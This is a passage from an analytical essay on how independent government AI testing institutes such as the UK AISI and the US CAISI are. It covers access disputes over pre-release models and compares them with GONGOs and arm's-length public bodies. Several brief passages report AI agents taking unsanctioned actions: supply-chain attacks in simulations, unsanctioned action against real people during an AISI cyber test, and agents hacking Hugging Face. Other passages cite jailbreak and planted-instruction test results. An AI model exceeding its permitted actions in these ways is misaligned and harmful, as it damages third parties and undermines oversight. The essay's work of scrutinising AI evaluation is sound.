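The weakness of this arrangement became obvious on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with strong hacking abilities, to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times's report that this was the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did have access.

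Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had "made clear" that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that AISI talked to Anthropic and other companies every day and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The letter made the refusal look less like a judgment on AISI, but it also showed that a long relationship with a developer had not been enough to get AISI access to the model.

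Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes a senior official's reason, that "they're American companies". The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, adds that a British official confirmed the story.

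The senior US official also told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had already finished testing Astra or the policy had exceptions. It is also uncertain whether the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1, because Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says only that Anthropic "appears" to have followed it.

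The US government had already intervened over access to AI models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a letter of 12 June in which the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

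The dispute strained AISI's independence from the government of the country where the developers are based, which the usual question about "government or industry" leaves out. Anthropic held the model, but the US government had a say in who could see it. A British law compelling disclosure might have helped less than its supporters hope, since a company can't easily obey two governments that give opposite orders.

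On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him saying the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers "to retain access". Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. They seem to be counting from Politico's report, which came more than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 was released.

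The announcement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Argon is a Google model and the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express notes that the government did not list all the models under test. It also quotes Narayan's caution that a country relying on "someone else's technology" must be realistic about how long any outcome will last.

AISI's closeness to ministers helped it here, since they could raise the matter with another government in a way that a non-profit could not. But if access depends on diplomacy, ministers have a new reason to avoid a report that would annoy the US government.

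AISI's publications show no sign of that so far. On 28 September, while the dispute was still open, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust. Because of the dispute, AISI lost early access to a model and the public lost a possible report on it, but the dispute did not visibly change any finding.

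Commentators drew different lessons. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right about capacity, an American review cannot fully replace the British one.

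### What the institute may publish

The government keeps some control over what the public learns about AISI's work. When asked which companies had given the institute early access to their models, Narayan replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test or on access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. AISI therefore aims to publish results "where possible". He used the same wording in *Grok* (2026) when an MP asked what information the department held on AISI's assessment of xAI's chatbot.

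"Where possible" is a weak promise because it sets no deadline and doesn't specify who decides. An outsider can't tell whether a report is missing because of a developer's trade secret, a danger to the public or a minister's convenience. A contract that let AISI publish after a fixed delay, with only hazardous details removed, would greatly increase its formal independence.

AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to Narayan. The titles and summaries on its blog then named only two models it had evaluated, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Raconteur also counted two detailed evaluations, compared with 22 models that AISI had tested and reported on without naming them.

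AISI has since become more open. By late October 2026, nine of its posts named a tested model in the title or summary, seven of them from the previous year. They name twelve models, six from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and three from Chinese developers. This is a minimum, since the body of a post may name others. No Google model is named in those titles or summaries, although AISI tests Gemini.

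That pattern may have an innocent explanation. Google may have launched fewer models with worrying hacking abilities, or AISI may have put its Gemini results in reports that cover several systems. But readers can't compare developers when most results are anonymous. Anonymity also removes much of the pressure a bad result would put on a company.

Ministers can influence how people read a finding without changing it. In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, led with the news that safeguards were improving. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. However,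 the press release also said that every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

A journalist's account of the same report, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, instead opened with the growing biological and chemical risks, and pointed out that the strength of safeguards varied widely with the effort each company made. The published report did include the adverse findings. Leung herself told reporters that the improvement in safeguards was "a really positive story", so the cheerful version came not only from ministers.

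### The American institute and DeepSeek

The American institute was similarly renamed, with a more openly political purpose. In June 2025 Lutnick gave CAISI its present name, which no longer mentions safety. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Besides testing models, CAISI was to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. That duty gives it an interest in how American models compare with foreign ones.

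Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. Conrad Stosz, a former acting director, now chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. Directors who change with the administration lack the protection that counts most in Gilardi's index, though such turnover is normal in Washington after an election and does not prove that anyone interfered with a test.

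CAISI also relies on agreements with developers. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported in May that CAISI had added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its partners. A spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which date from 2024, continued under updated memoranda of understanding. Unlike the British government, the US government can put real pressure on these companies, as it showed a few weeks later with its order to Anthropic.

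The hardest test of CAISI's independence is its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for CAISI to examine Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, and published the results on 30 September 2025.

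In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

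In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, argued that CAISI's evaluation had found no hidden code or data theft and had turned ordinary weaknesses into a security scare. His objection is stronger against the framing than against the measurements, because a model vulnerable to a well-known jailbreak is less safe to deploy even if it contains no hidden code and steals no data.

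The choice of tests is easier to criticise. A benchmark of Chinese Communist Party narratives is unlikely to make an American model look bad, and CAISI announced no equivalent test for US government narratives. Ministers shaped the agenda and the presentation, but no one has shown that they changed any results. The results are still somewhat less credible because, as noted earlier, a government would welcome bad news about a rival.

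The discount need not be large, because outsiders can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the public tests, though not the private benchmarks. Later British work also offers a partial check. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. That month AISI reported on its own that recent open models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The British results support the claim of an American lead but also suggest that it is shrinking, which is less welcome news for Washington.

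### The case for a tester inside the state

Defenders of state institutes can answer that these bodies have no commercial stake in the result. AISI doesn't sell evaluations, so it doesn't need to please a developer to win the next contract. Its chair gave up his shares in Anthropic when he joined. This is a good answer to a charge of bias towards a company, but it doesn't address a government's wish to see its AI policy succeed.

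They can also point out that a public institute can employ people with security clearance and work with agencies that hold secret information, which matters when a test might produce usable instructions for making a weapon. Kyle's letter lists the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among AISI's partners. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star. However, cleared staff often can't show outsiders their evidence, which makes the institute's reports harder to check.

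The best argument for AISI's independence is its record of adverse findings. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its published criticism covers the companies it most depends on for access. It has also published damaging information about itself, which a body that cared only about its reputation would have had reason to withhold. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how staff noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test on 28 July 2026 and discovered that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters.

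Critics in Parliament have focused on the fact that publishing a flaw does not ensure it gets fixed. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. The minister replied that AISI had tested the models and that the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, later made the same complaint, saying that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth".

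This criticism concerns AISI's power rather than its independence. AISI could be entirely free to report what it finds and still be unable to stop a release. But a lack of power can affect independence, because a tester that developers can shut out has to weigh the risk of losing access if it offends them. In September, Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pressed the government in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) on whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had hacked the platform Hugging Face. By October, Taylor was asking in a headline in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether the institute was "still fit for purpose".

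In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told de Zoete that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting, and had then been offered a date when members would be away. The delay matters, even if it was only bad administration, because Parliament is one of the few bodies outside government that could ask AISI, in private if necessary, what it has found and not published.

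## Government-organised NGOs and the problem of disguise

The harshest term for a state-funded body that associates with NGOs is *GONGO*, or government-organised non-governmental organisation. It means a body that a government sets up or steers and that presents itself as civil society. If a state AI institute became a GONGO by joining an independent network, readers would have good reason to distrust both the institute and the members that admitted it. But people use the term for very different bodies, from a Russian youth group to an American charity that works on birth defects.

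*Conceptualizing Government-Organized Non-Governmental Organizations* (Hasmath, Hildebrandt and Hsu, 2019) distinguishes government-organised NGOs (GONGOs) as organisations that began at a government's request and whose leaders the government chooses. Hasmath and colleagues think other scholars have paid too much attention to origins, because an organisation's ties to a government can weaken or strengthen later. The March of Dimes, for example, began as a campaign against polio run out of Franklin Roosevelt's White House and then became independent. The paper calls such a body a "spun-off" GONGO. It uses "government-influenced NGO" for an organisation that no government founded but that now works closely with one and may have officials on its board.

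GONGOs and NGOs get their power from different sources. Médecins Sans Frontières raised 89% of its income from about 5.7 million private donors, whereas a typical GONGO depends on state grants. An NGO's statements carry weight because the public believes nobody controls it. In liberal democracies, a GONGO's closeness to government makes it less credible. In authoritarian states, people expect every organisation to deal with the government, and the tie can even add to a GONGO's credibility. The China Youth Development Foundation, for example, has used its links with the Communist Youth League to raise its standing.

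NGOs and government-organised NGOs (GONGOs) both put issues on the political agenda, supply specialist information and monitor whether agreements work. An NGO usually applies pressure from outside, through lobbying and the media, while a GONGO does so privately from inside government. Of the three functions, monitoring is the closest to an AI evaluator's job. Hasmath and colleagues point out that a GONGO monitoring an agreement knows the government's other goals and may treat one problem leniently to help with another.

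Government-organised NGOs (GONGOs) answer first to their governments. Other NGOs also have accountability problems, since they may not represent most of the public and nobody in particular is responsible for checking their evidence. Both find it hard to keep innovating, and a ministry may take over a GONGO's new programme if it succeeds.

In *What Is a GONGO?*, Naím (2007), then editor in chief of *Foreign Policy*, describes governments funding and controlling NGOs, "often stealthily". He accepts that some of these government-organised NGOs (GONGOs) are benign and others irrelevant, but thinks many are dangerous. One of his examples is the Myanmar Women's Affairs Federation, run by the wives of the ruling generals, which attacked the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. He wants independent agencies to rate NGOs on their backers, independence and record, as credit agencies rate borrowers.

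### Money, control and concealment

Naím's description combines state money, state control and concealment, though they often occur separately. CARE UK, an aid charity, got 46% of its income from public sources in the year to June 2015, but public money does not by itself give ministers control, meaning the power to appoint a charity's leaders or decide what it says. Concealment means leading an audience to believe that the money or the control isn't there.

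The US government funded similar work first secretly and then openly, which makes it a useful comparison. In 1967 the public learned that the CIA had been secretly funding political and labour groups abroad. CounterPunch's *Why They Hate Our Kind Hearts Too* (2006), a polemical article, attributes most of the shock to the involvement of familiar American bodies such as the National Education Association and the American Newspaper Guild. In 1983 Congress created the National Endowment for Democracy (NED) to do openly some of what the CIA had done covertly.

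Before 1967, readers of a statement from one of these associations had no reason to ask whether it suited the CIA, whereas after 1983 anyone could look up who funded the NED and discount its views accordingly. A leaning can even make some statements more informative, but only to readers who know about it, as the earlier example of the reluctant institute showed. This suggests that concealment is what turns a public body into a GONGO.

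Some GONGOs hide nothing, so that claim is too strong. Naím calls the NED a GONGO, although he sat on its board and described its spending as perfectly transparent and its directors as completely independent. He then asks, "But why should you believe me?" Each of Germany's six political foundations is openly linked to a party and receives state subsidies. Hasmath and colleagues class them as party-organised NGOs, a category closely related to GONGOs. Their definition doesn't mention concealment.

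Openness hasn't ended the complaints about the NED either. According to an article on Global Policy Forum's site, most of the $10.5m the NED handed out in Nicaragua around the 1990 election went to opponents of the ruling Sandinistas, who lost. In 2002 the NED funded Venezuelan groups that backed a short-lived coup against Hugo Chávez. Critics of this funding know where it came from and object to its purpose.

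A government-organised NGO (GONGO) can be open about its ties to government, but concealing them does harm by stopping an audience from discounting the group's claims as it otherwise would. Disclosure by the funder may not be enough to prevent this if the people listening to the group don't know about the tie. For example, a group that receives money from the National Endowment for Democracy (NED) can still introduce itself at home as a purely local movement.

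### Chinese groups at the United Nations

The best recent numbers on disguised GONGOs come from *China Targets*, a 2025 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 42 media partners. ICIJ examined all 106 NGOs from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan that have UN consultative status, and classed 59 of them (56%) as GONGOs. Consultative status lets NGOs speak and hold events at the Human Rights Council in Geneva, and the UN expects those that have it to act free of government interference.

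According to ICIJ's *Inside China Targets*, reporters included an organisation in the count if it met any one of three criteria: the Chinese state supplied more than half its money, a serving government or party official helped to lead it, or it made pro-China statements at the UN. Only 28 of the 59 organisations met two or more.

The last criterion is the weakest, because an independent group might sincerely approve of its government. However, the total doesn't depend heavily on it. ICIJ found officials in senior posts at 46 of the organisations, so at most 13 of the 59 were counted for their statements alone. Ignoring both statements and money would still leave 46 of the 106, or 43%.

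Appointments were a much better guide than funding to which organisations were GONGOs. Only ten of the organisations got most of their money from the state, so a search based on funding would have missed most of the GONGOs.

Written pledges of loyalty are less useful for telling Chinese groups apart. ICIJ found that 53 of the organisations publicly pledge loyalty to the Communist Party and that 12 let the party intervene in their decisions. CECC's *UPR Stakeholders’ Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports* reports that staff of a US congressional commission on China looked at 41 mainland organisations that had made submissions to a UN review of China's human rights record. They found the charters of 27 online, and 24 of those required loyalty to the party. The commission belongs to a rival government that would welcome this result, but anyone who reads Chinese can check the charters.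 Because almost every charter contains the clause, it is weak evidence of which groups the party actually runs.

The disguise was often thin, and reporters who compared the Chinese and English versions of an organisation's website sometimes found that only the Chinese version showed its ties to the party. The China Society for Human Rights Studies describes itself as China's largest NGO devoted to promoting human rights, but three of its top leaders hold party positions. A representative told ICIJ that "we are simply an academic institution". A reader in Beijing might readily recognise what the group is, but a diplomat in Geneva who knew only its English name could easily mistake it for an independent NGO.

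### How disguise does its damage

The most direct harm GONGOs do is to take scarce places that critics could have used. When the Human Rights Council completed a review of China in 2024, it had ten speaking slots for NGOs. Chinese organisations took five, and ICIJ classed all five as GONGOs. The news agency AFP, which attended, reported in a story carried by Terra Daily that more than half the groups were pro-government, perhaps because it also counted sympathetic groups from other countries.

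The number of these groups grew fast after reports of mass detention in Xinjiang drew international attention. ICIJ counted three Chinese NGOs on the Council's speaker lists in 2018 and 33 in 2024, when they made about 300 appearances. In its account of its methods, ICIJ puts the growth in the number of organisations at more than twentyfold, but a rise from three to 33 is elevenfold. The larger figure may refer to appearances.

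The groups then use their places to praise the government. ICIJ reviewed hundreds of their statements from 2018 to 2024 and found that a clear majority favoured China and none criticised it. At the 2024 session, a speaker for the Beijing Crafts Council and the China Ethnic Minority Association praised the government's support for ethnic handicrafts and its respect for traditions in places such as Xinjiang. The subject sounds harmless, and the speaker appears to have no official reason to defend the state.

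A simple calculation shows how sponsored groups can help a government when listeners think they are independent. Suppose that an independent group criticises a country with a bad record 80% of the time and a country with a good record 20% of the time. A listener with no view either way hears five groups criticise the country and five praise it. If she thinks all ten are independent, the praise and the criticism cancel out. If she knows that the five that praised it are sponsored and would have done so whatever its record, she can ignore them, and the five criticisms make her almost certain that the record is bad. In reality she should be less certain, since critics often rely on the same evidence.

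Some GONGOs also try to silence critics. Activists told ICIJ that delegates from Chinese groups had photographed them inside UN buildings, which frightened people with relatives in China. In 2022 nearly 1,000 organisations, including 20 Chinese NGOs with consultative status, published a letter urging Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, not to release her report on Xinjiang. She released it minutes before her term ended.

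The last harm is to genuine NGOs, because audiences that know about GONGOs but can't identify them may start to doubt every NGO. In the example, this would be a mistake, because the listener has reason to discount only the praise, as she would with an institute that suppresses adverse findings. But if she also suspects that a rival government is paying the critics, as Beijing's supporters allege, she has reason to doubt both sides.

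The UN's human rights office has declined to sort "authentic" NGOs from the others, telling ICIJ that the distinction was unworkable and open to abuse. Each question put to an NGO applying for UN status delays its application, and ISHR, a Geneva organisation that trains human rights activists, found that China asked 18% of all such questions between 2020 and 2024. A power to declare NGOs inauthentic could be even more useful to a government that wanted to keep its critics out.

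### Observers who always approve

Election observation shows that a body can mislead people even if it is open about belonging to governments. Ten organisations observed Azerbaijan's parliamentary election in February 2020. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) concluded in a 42-page report that restrictive laws and the political climate had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics, concluded in a ten-page report that the election was competitive, open and free. A third group praised the election for meeting the OSCE's standards.

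Researchers use the terms "low-quality" or "zombie" observers for election observer groups that are neither willing nor able to report fraud. These groups may send a handful of people for election day only, visit few polling stations and announce their approval before the polls close. They attended about 23% of national elections in 2000 and about 39% in 2020, while the number of elections with high-quality observers stayed roughly level. The exact figures depend on how one grades an observer, but the rise is clear enough.

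Democracies as well as dictatorships invite zombie observers. South Africa, a democracy, has hosted low-quality observers from its regional organisation, as has Zimbabwe. Countries are more likely to host zombie observers if they belong to a regional organisation made up mostly of authoritarian states, or if they have close ties to Russia. These are correlations, but they suggest that foreign policy explains part of the growth in zombie observers.

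Many of these observers are not GONGOs, because they belong to organisations of states and don't deny it. But they imitate the method of serious observers by sending a mission, holding a press conference and publishing a final report. Voters who can't tell a parallel vote count from a brief visit may believe them anyway. The comparison is uncomfortable for state AI safety institutes, because an institute can be open about who owns it and still approve a model without looking hard for flaws.

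### A state-run institute on the EU's list of NGOs

Poor record-keeping sometimes lets a body pass for an NGO. The European Court of Auditors' *Transparency of EU funding granted to NGOs* (2025) examined €7.4bn that the EU and its member states committed to NGOs under selected internal policies between 2021 and 2023. The auditors found that there was no reliable overview of who had received it.

Organisations got onto the list by declaring themselves to be NGOs, and the European Commission then checked only that they were private and non-profit. It treated any body that was not legally public as independent of government and did not check whether officials controlled the governing board. The field that should have shown whether a recipient was an NGO was blank for over 70,000 recipients, more than 90% of the total.

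Delano's *Over €7bn granted to NGOs without any real transparency* and Eunews both report that the auditors found a large research institute recorded as an NGO although only government representatives sat on its governing body. That makes it almost a textbook GONGO, though nobody has shown that the institute meant to deceive anyone. The people who run it may have given little thought to the category they chose, but anyone who relied on the EU's list would have been just as wrong as if the mislabelling had been deliberate.

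Kergueno of Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, argues in *Setting the record straight* (2025) that most of the audit's scope would apply equally to companies and other recipients of EU money. That is a fair objection to singling out NGOs for poor financial disclosure, but it doesn't answer the point about classification, because a company gains no reputation for independence from being listed as a company. The audit also didn't uncover widespread misconduct. According to Euronews' *European Commission slammed for 'opaque' funding of NGOs* (2025), the auditors found no NGO in breach of EU values, though they sampled only 90 contracts.

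Some countries have stricter tests that an association of evaluators could copy. In Greece, no public body may take part in running an NGO. In Lithuania, an organisation does not count as an NGO if municipalities control it, or if other outside bodies that are not NGOs hold more than 30% of the votes in its general assembly. Both rules depend on who governs an organisation, which the Commission failed to check. The auditors asked the Commission to say by the end of 2025 what "independence from government" requires beyond being a private body.

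### GONGOs that do useful work

Defenders of GONGOs say that the focus on spies and stooges misrepresents them. Hasmath and colleagues cite research on Azam, a Malaysian GONGO that protected the environment and promoted sustainable development even though two of its three official objectives served the government. They also recall that in 1967 Alan Pifer, president of the Carnegie Corporation, saw nothing sinister in the American organisations that the state had created and largely funded. He thought they existed to give the government specialist services, flexibility and independent judgment, though he noted that they still had to answer to it.

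Foreign donors have trusted GONGOs with a lot of money. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gave Chinese GONGOs about 40% of its $800m for China before it left the country in 2013. Some bodies become independent, as the March of Dimes did, so an organisation's origins are a poor guide to what it will be like in 20 years.

These are good reasons not to treat "GONGO" as an insult, but they apply mainly to organisations that provide services. A donor can count how many patients a clinic treated without caring much who appointed its director. Readers of an evaluation have to trust the evaluator's judgement that a model is safe or dangerous, because few of them can repeat the test. The useful work of health or conservation GONGOs is therefore little reason to believe a disguised state body's report on an AI model.

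### AI bodies of mixed origin

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the most interesting AI case. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to well-connected Chinese experts who had long warned about severe risks from AI. These experts became keen to set up a counterpart to the British and American institutes after those were announced in November 2023. CnAISDA debuted in Paris in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

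Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who champions the association, says it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues think this is credible but could not establish exactly how the association relates to the state. As of June 2025, they saw no sign that it had its own staff or budget, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. It was unclear who funded it or who appointed its leaders. It also didn't appear to be set up to test models. Its main job was to represent China in discussions abroad.

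CnAISDA does not fit neatly into the definition of a GONGO. Experts pushed for it, which suggests an origin partly outside government, but some of those experts advise the state and some of the members belong to a ministry. It calls itself China's version of an AI safety institute, which encourages foreigners to see it as more official than they otherwise might, whereas the groups in Geneva present themselves as independent of the state. A foreign partner may therefore overestimate the association's authority over Chinese developers.

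The association presents itself slightly differently at home and abroad. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be a way to stress safety to foreigners and growth to a domestic audience. The contrast is much milder than the one ICIJ found on some NGOs' websites, since both names include both words.

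The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a research institute that develops advanced AI. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes BAAI as "government-backed". That phrase could mean anything from a founding grant to full government control of BAAI's budget and the appointment of its director, so it does not establish whether BAAI meets the tests that Hasmath and colleagues set, though the name "academy" does not suggest a grassroots group.

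BAAI matters here because it mixes with independent scientists. It is closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have issued joint warnings about extreme risks, and it hosts safety discussions at its yearly conference with foreign speakers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Readers of a joint statement might reasonably want to know that a participant had government backing and also built AI models. For a body that wanted to evaluate other developers' models, its own interest as a developer may matter more than its government backing.

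Singapore's AI Verify Foundation is more open about its ties. In the Foundation's *What our general members say*, a member company refers to AI Verify as the platform of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state regulator, so the Foundation takes its name from a government tool for testing AI. The ministry for digital development (MDDI) announced in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025) that the Foundation and IMDA were jointly launching a pilot to work out good practice for testing AI applications. The joint launch doesn't show who provides most of the Foundation's money or appoints its board, but the announcement makes clear that the Foundation works with the state.

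The Foundation's members know about its tie to the government, and some joined because of it. Adobe welcomed the chance to work with "government bodies such as IMDA", and the testing company Bureau Veritas expected closer collaboration with regulators. Members also include the state research agency A*STAR, AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud, and companies that sell AI tests. The Foundation's goals of spreading good practice and building trust in AI suit the government and most members equally well. Outsiders should probably worry less about hidden state control than about how willing such a group would be to publish a bad result about a member.

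### Why an openly governmental institute does not fit

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American CAISI have two of the three features that Naím combined in the term "GONGO". Both are publicly funded, and ministers can choose their leaders and rename them. But neither claims to be non-governmental. AISI describes itself as state-backed, and CAISI is part of a federal agency. If ministers dictated every word AISI published, its independence would be in serious doubt, but it would still be an ordinary public body rather than a GONGO. How far such bodies can be independent of ministers is a separate question.

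An institute could still end up disguised without meaning to. If a network describes all its members as independent civil-society evaluators and issues a joint report under its own name, a journalist who quotes the report may not realise that one member is a government department. The EU's list disguised the state-run research institute in the same way. The network could avoid this by identifying state members on its member list and on everything they sign.

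The members of an evaluator network most likely to resemble a GONGO are probably non-profits. An evaluator that no government founded might now get most of its money from a state institute, have officials on its board and still call itself independent. Hasmath and colleagues would call it a government-influenced NGO. If it did not disclose the money and the board seats, its readers would know less about its government ties than AISI's readers know about AISI's. A network that admitted this evaluator without asking about its board, but excluded AISI, would be excluding the body whose government ties are public.

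## Public bodies at arm's length from government

An *arm's-length body* is a public body that the state funds but that operates at some distance from ministers. Such a body can be open about its state funding and still prevent ministers from influencing its findings. Governments have long used arm's-length bodies to set interest rates, measure unemployment and test household appliances. *Hybrid public body* is a wider term for any organisation that combines features of a government department with those of a company or charity, such as its own board, earned income or freedom from civil-service pay rules.

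### Four mixed forms

The British word *quango* is short for "quasi-autonomous non-governmental organisation". Dennett's *Arms length bodies*, a chapter for law students, treats it as the everyday name for a non-departmental public body (NDPB), which carries out a government function without belonging to a department. According to the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies*, an NDPB has its own legal personality and usually gets its money as a grant from a department. Ministers normally appoint its chair and non-executive members.

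In Britain, an executive agency is closer to ministers than an NDPB is, because it remains legally part of its department. A non-ministerial department is further from ministers and usually has its own budget. Governments use this form where they think direct political oversight is unnecessary or inappropriate. Under a guiding principle in the Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook*, the choice among the three forms depends on how much freedom from ministers the body needs to do its job. AISI is a unit inside a department, which makes it formally closer to ministers than any of them.

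In the United States, a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) does long-term research for a government agency, but a university, non-profit or company runs it under contract. A state-endowed foundation gets capital from a government and operates under its own charter. The income from that capital protects the foundation from yearly budget decisions, though the government may still appoint its board.

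Outsiders can find it hard to tell which form a public body takes. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told a UK parliamentary committee that there is no clear answer to how many public bodies Britain has. The government's website lists about 580, but some are units inside departments. If a network of evaluators labelled a member only as a "public body", readers would therefore learn little about its distance from ministers.

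### What a mixed form gains and loses

Jonathan Koppell's *The Politics of Quasi-Government* (2003) compares American hybrids with ordinary agencies doing similar work in fields such as housing and export promotion. Hybrids appeal to governments because they can raise money outside the budget and escape some of the rules on hiring and pay. But Koppell concluded that elected officials found them harder to control, since threats to cut a budget matter less to a body with its own income. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, mortgage companies created by Congress and owned by private shareholders, had enough political influence to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

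Giving up some political control over an evaluator is desirable, because a minister who can't give it orders can't suppress its reports. Giving up accountability is more worrying, because somebody still has to be able to ask how the evaluator spent its money, why it chose its tests and whether they were any good.

British experience suggests that moving a body into a ministry doesn't necessarily make it more accountable. Gill and Dalton (2023), in *When should public bodies exist?*, cite research showing that the Border Force became less responsive to parliamentary committees after it joined the Home Office. They also report a National Audit Office warning that functions brought into departments can become less transparent if nobody publishes their accounts and performance figures separately. Executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies produce their own annual reports and accounts,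 but AISI's spending falls within its department's accounts, so Parliament sees less of it than it would if AISI were one of those bodies.

Chris Skelcher and Steven Rathgeb Smith studied non-profits in *Theorizing Hybridity* (2015). They start from the idea of an "institutional logic", a shared set of assumptions about what an organisation is for and how its people should behave. An organisation with two logics can keep them in separate departments, put them in separate but linked organisations, or blend them into something new. It can also become "blocked", meaning that it can't resolve the conflict between them and stops working properly.

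State AI institutes combine at least two ways of working, because scientists expect to publish while security officials expect to keep secrets. If each side could veto the other, an institute might publish very little even if no minister had interfered. Outsiders would have trouble telling it apart from one that a minister had silenced.

### The three tests, applied to AISI

Under British government guidance, a new arm's-length body must meet at least one of three tests: its function is technical and needs outside expertise; its function must be, and be seen to be, politically impartial; or someone independent of ministers must establish facts or figures with integrity. The same guidance states that the government should create such a body only as a "last resort", when there is no viable alternative.

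AISI's work easily passes the test of technical function. Few people can find a way around a frontier model's safeguards, and most of them work in industry. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. This shows that a government department can recruit the experts it needs, at least if it makes exceptions to its normal rules.

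Whether AISI's work requires political impartiality is less clear. Whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is not a party-political question, but whether to test models for political bias clearly is, and a minister has already decided it. The impartiality test also covers appearances, and AISI looks less impartial when its vice-chair also advises the government's AI Taskforce. AISI's published evaluations seem to need impartiality, but its confidential advice to ministers on national security may not, since ministers are entitled to advisers who work to their priorities.

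The test about establishing facts fits AISI best. A report that a model's safeguards failed is a finding of fact, and it may be inconvenient for a government that has just signed a partnership with the developer. Readers need to know that the minister's preferences would not have changed the finding.

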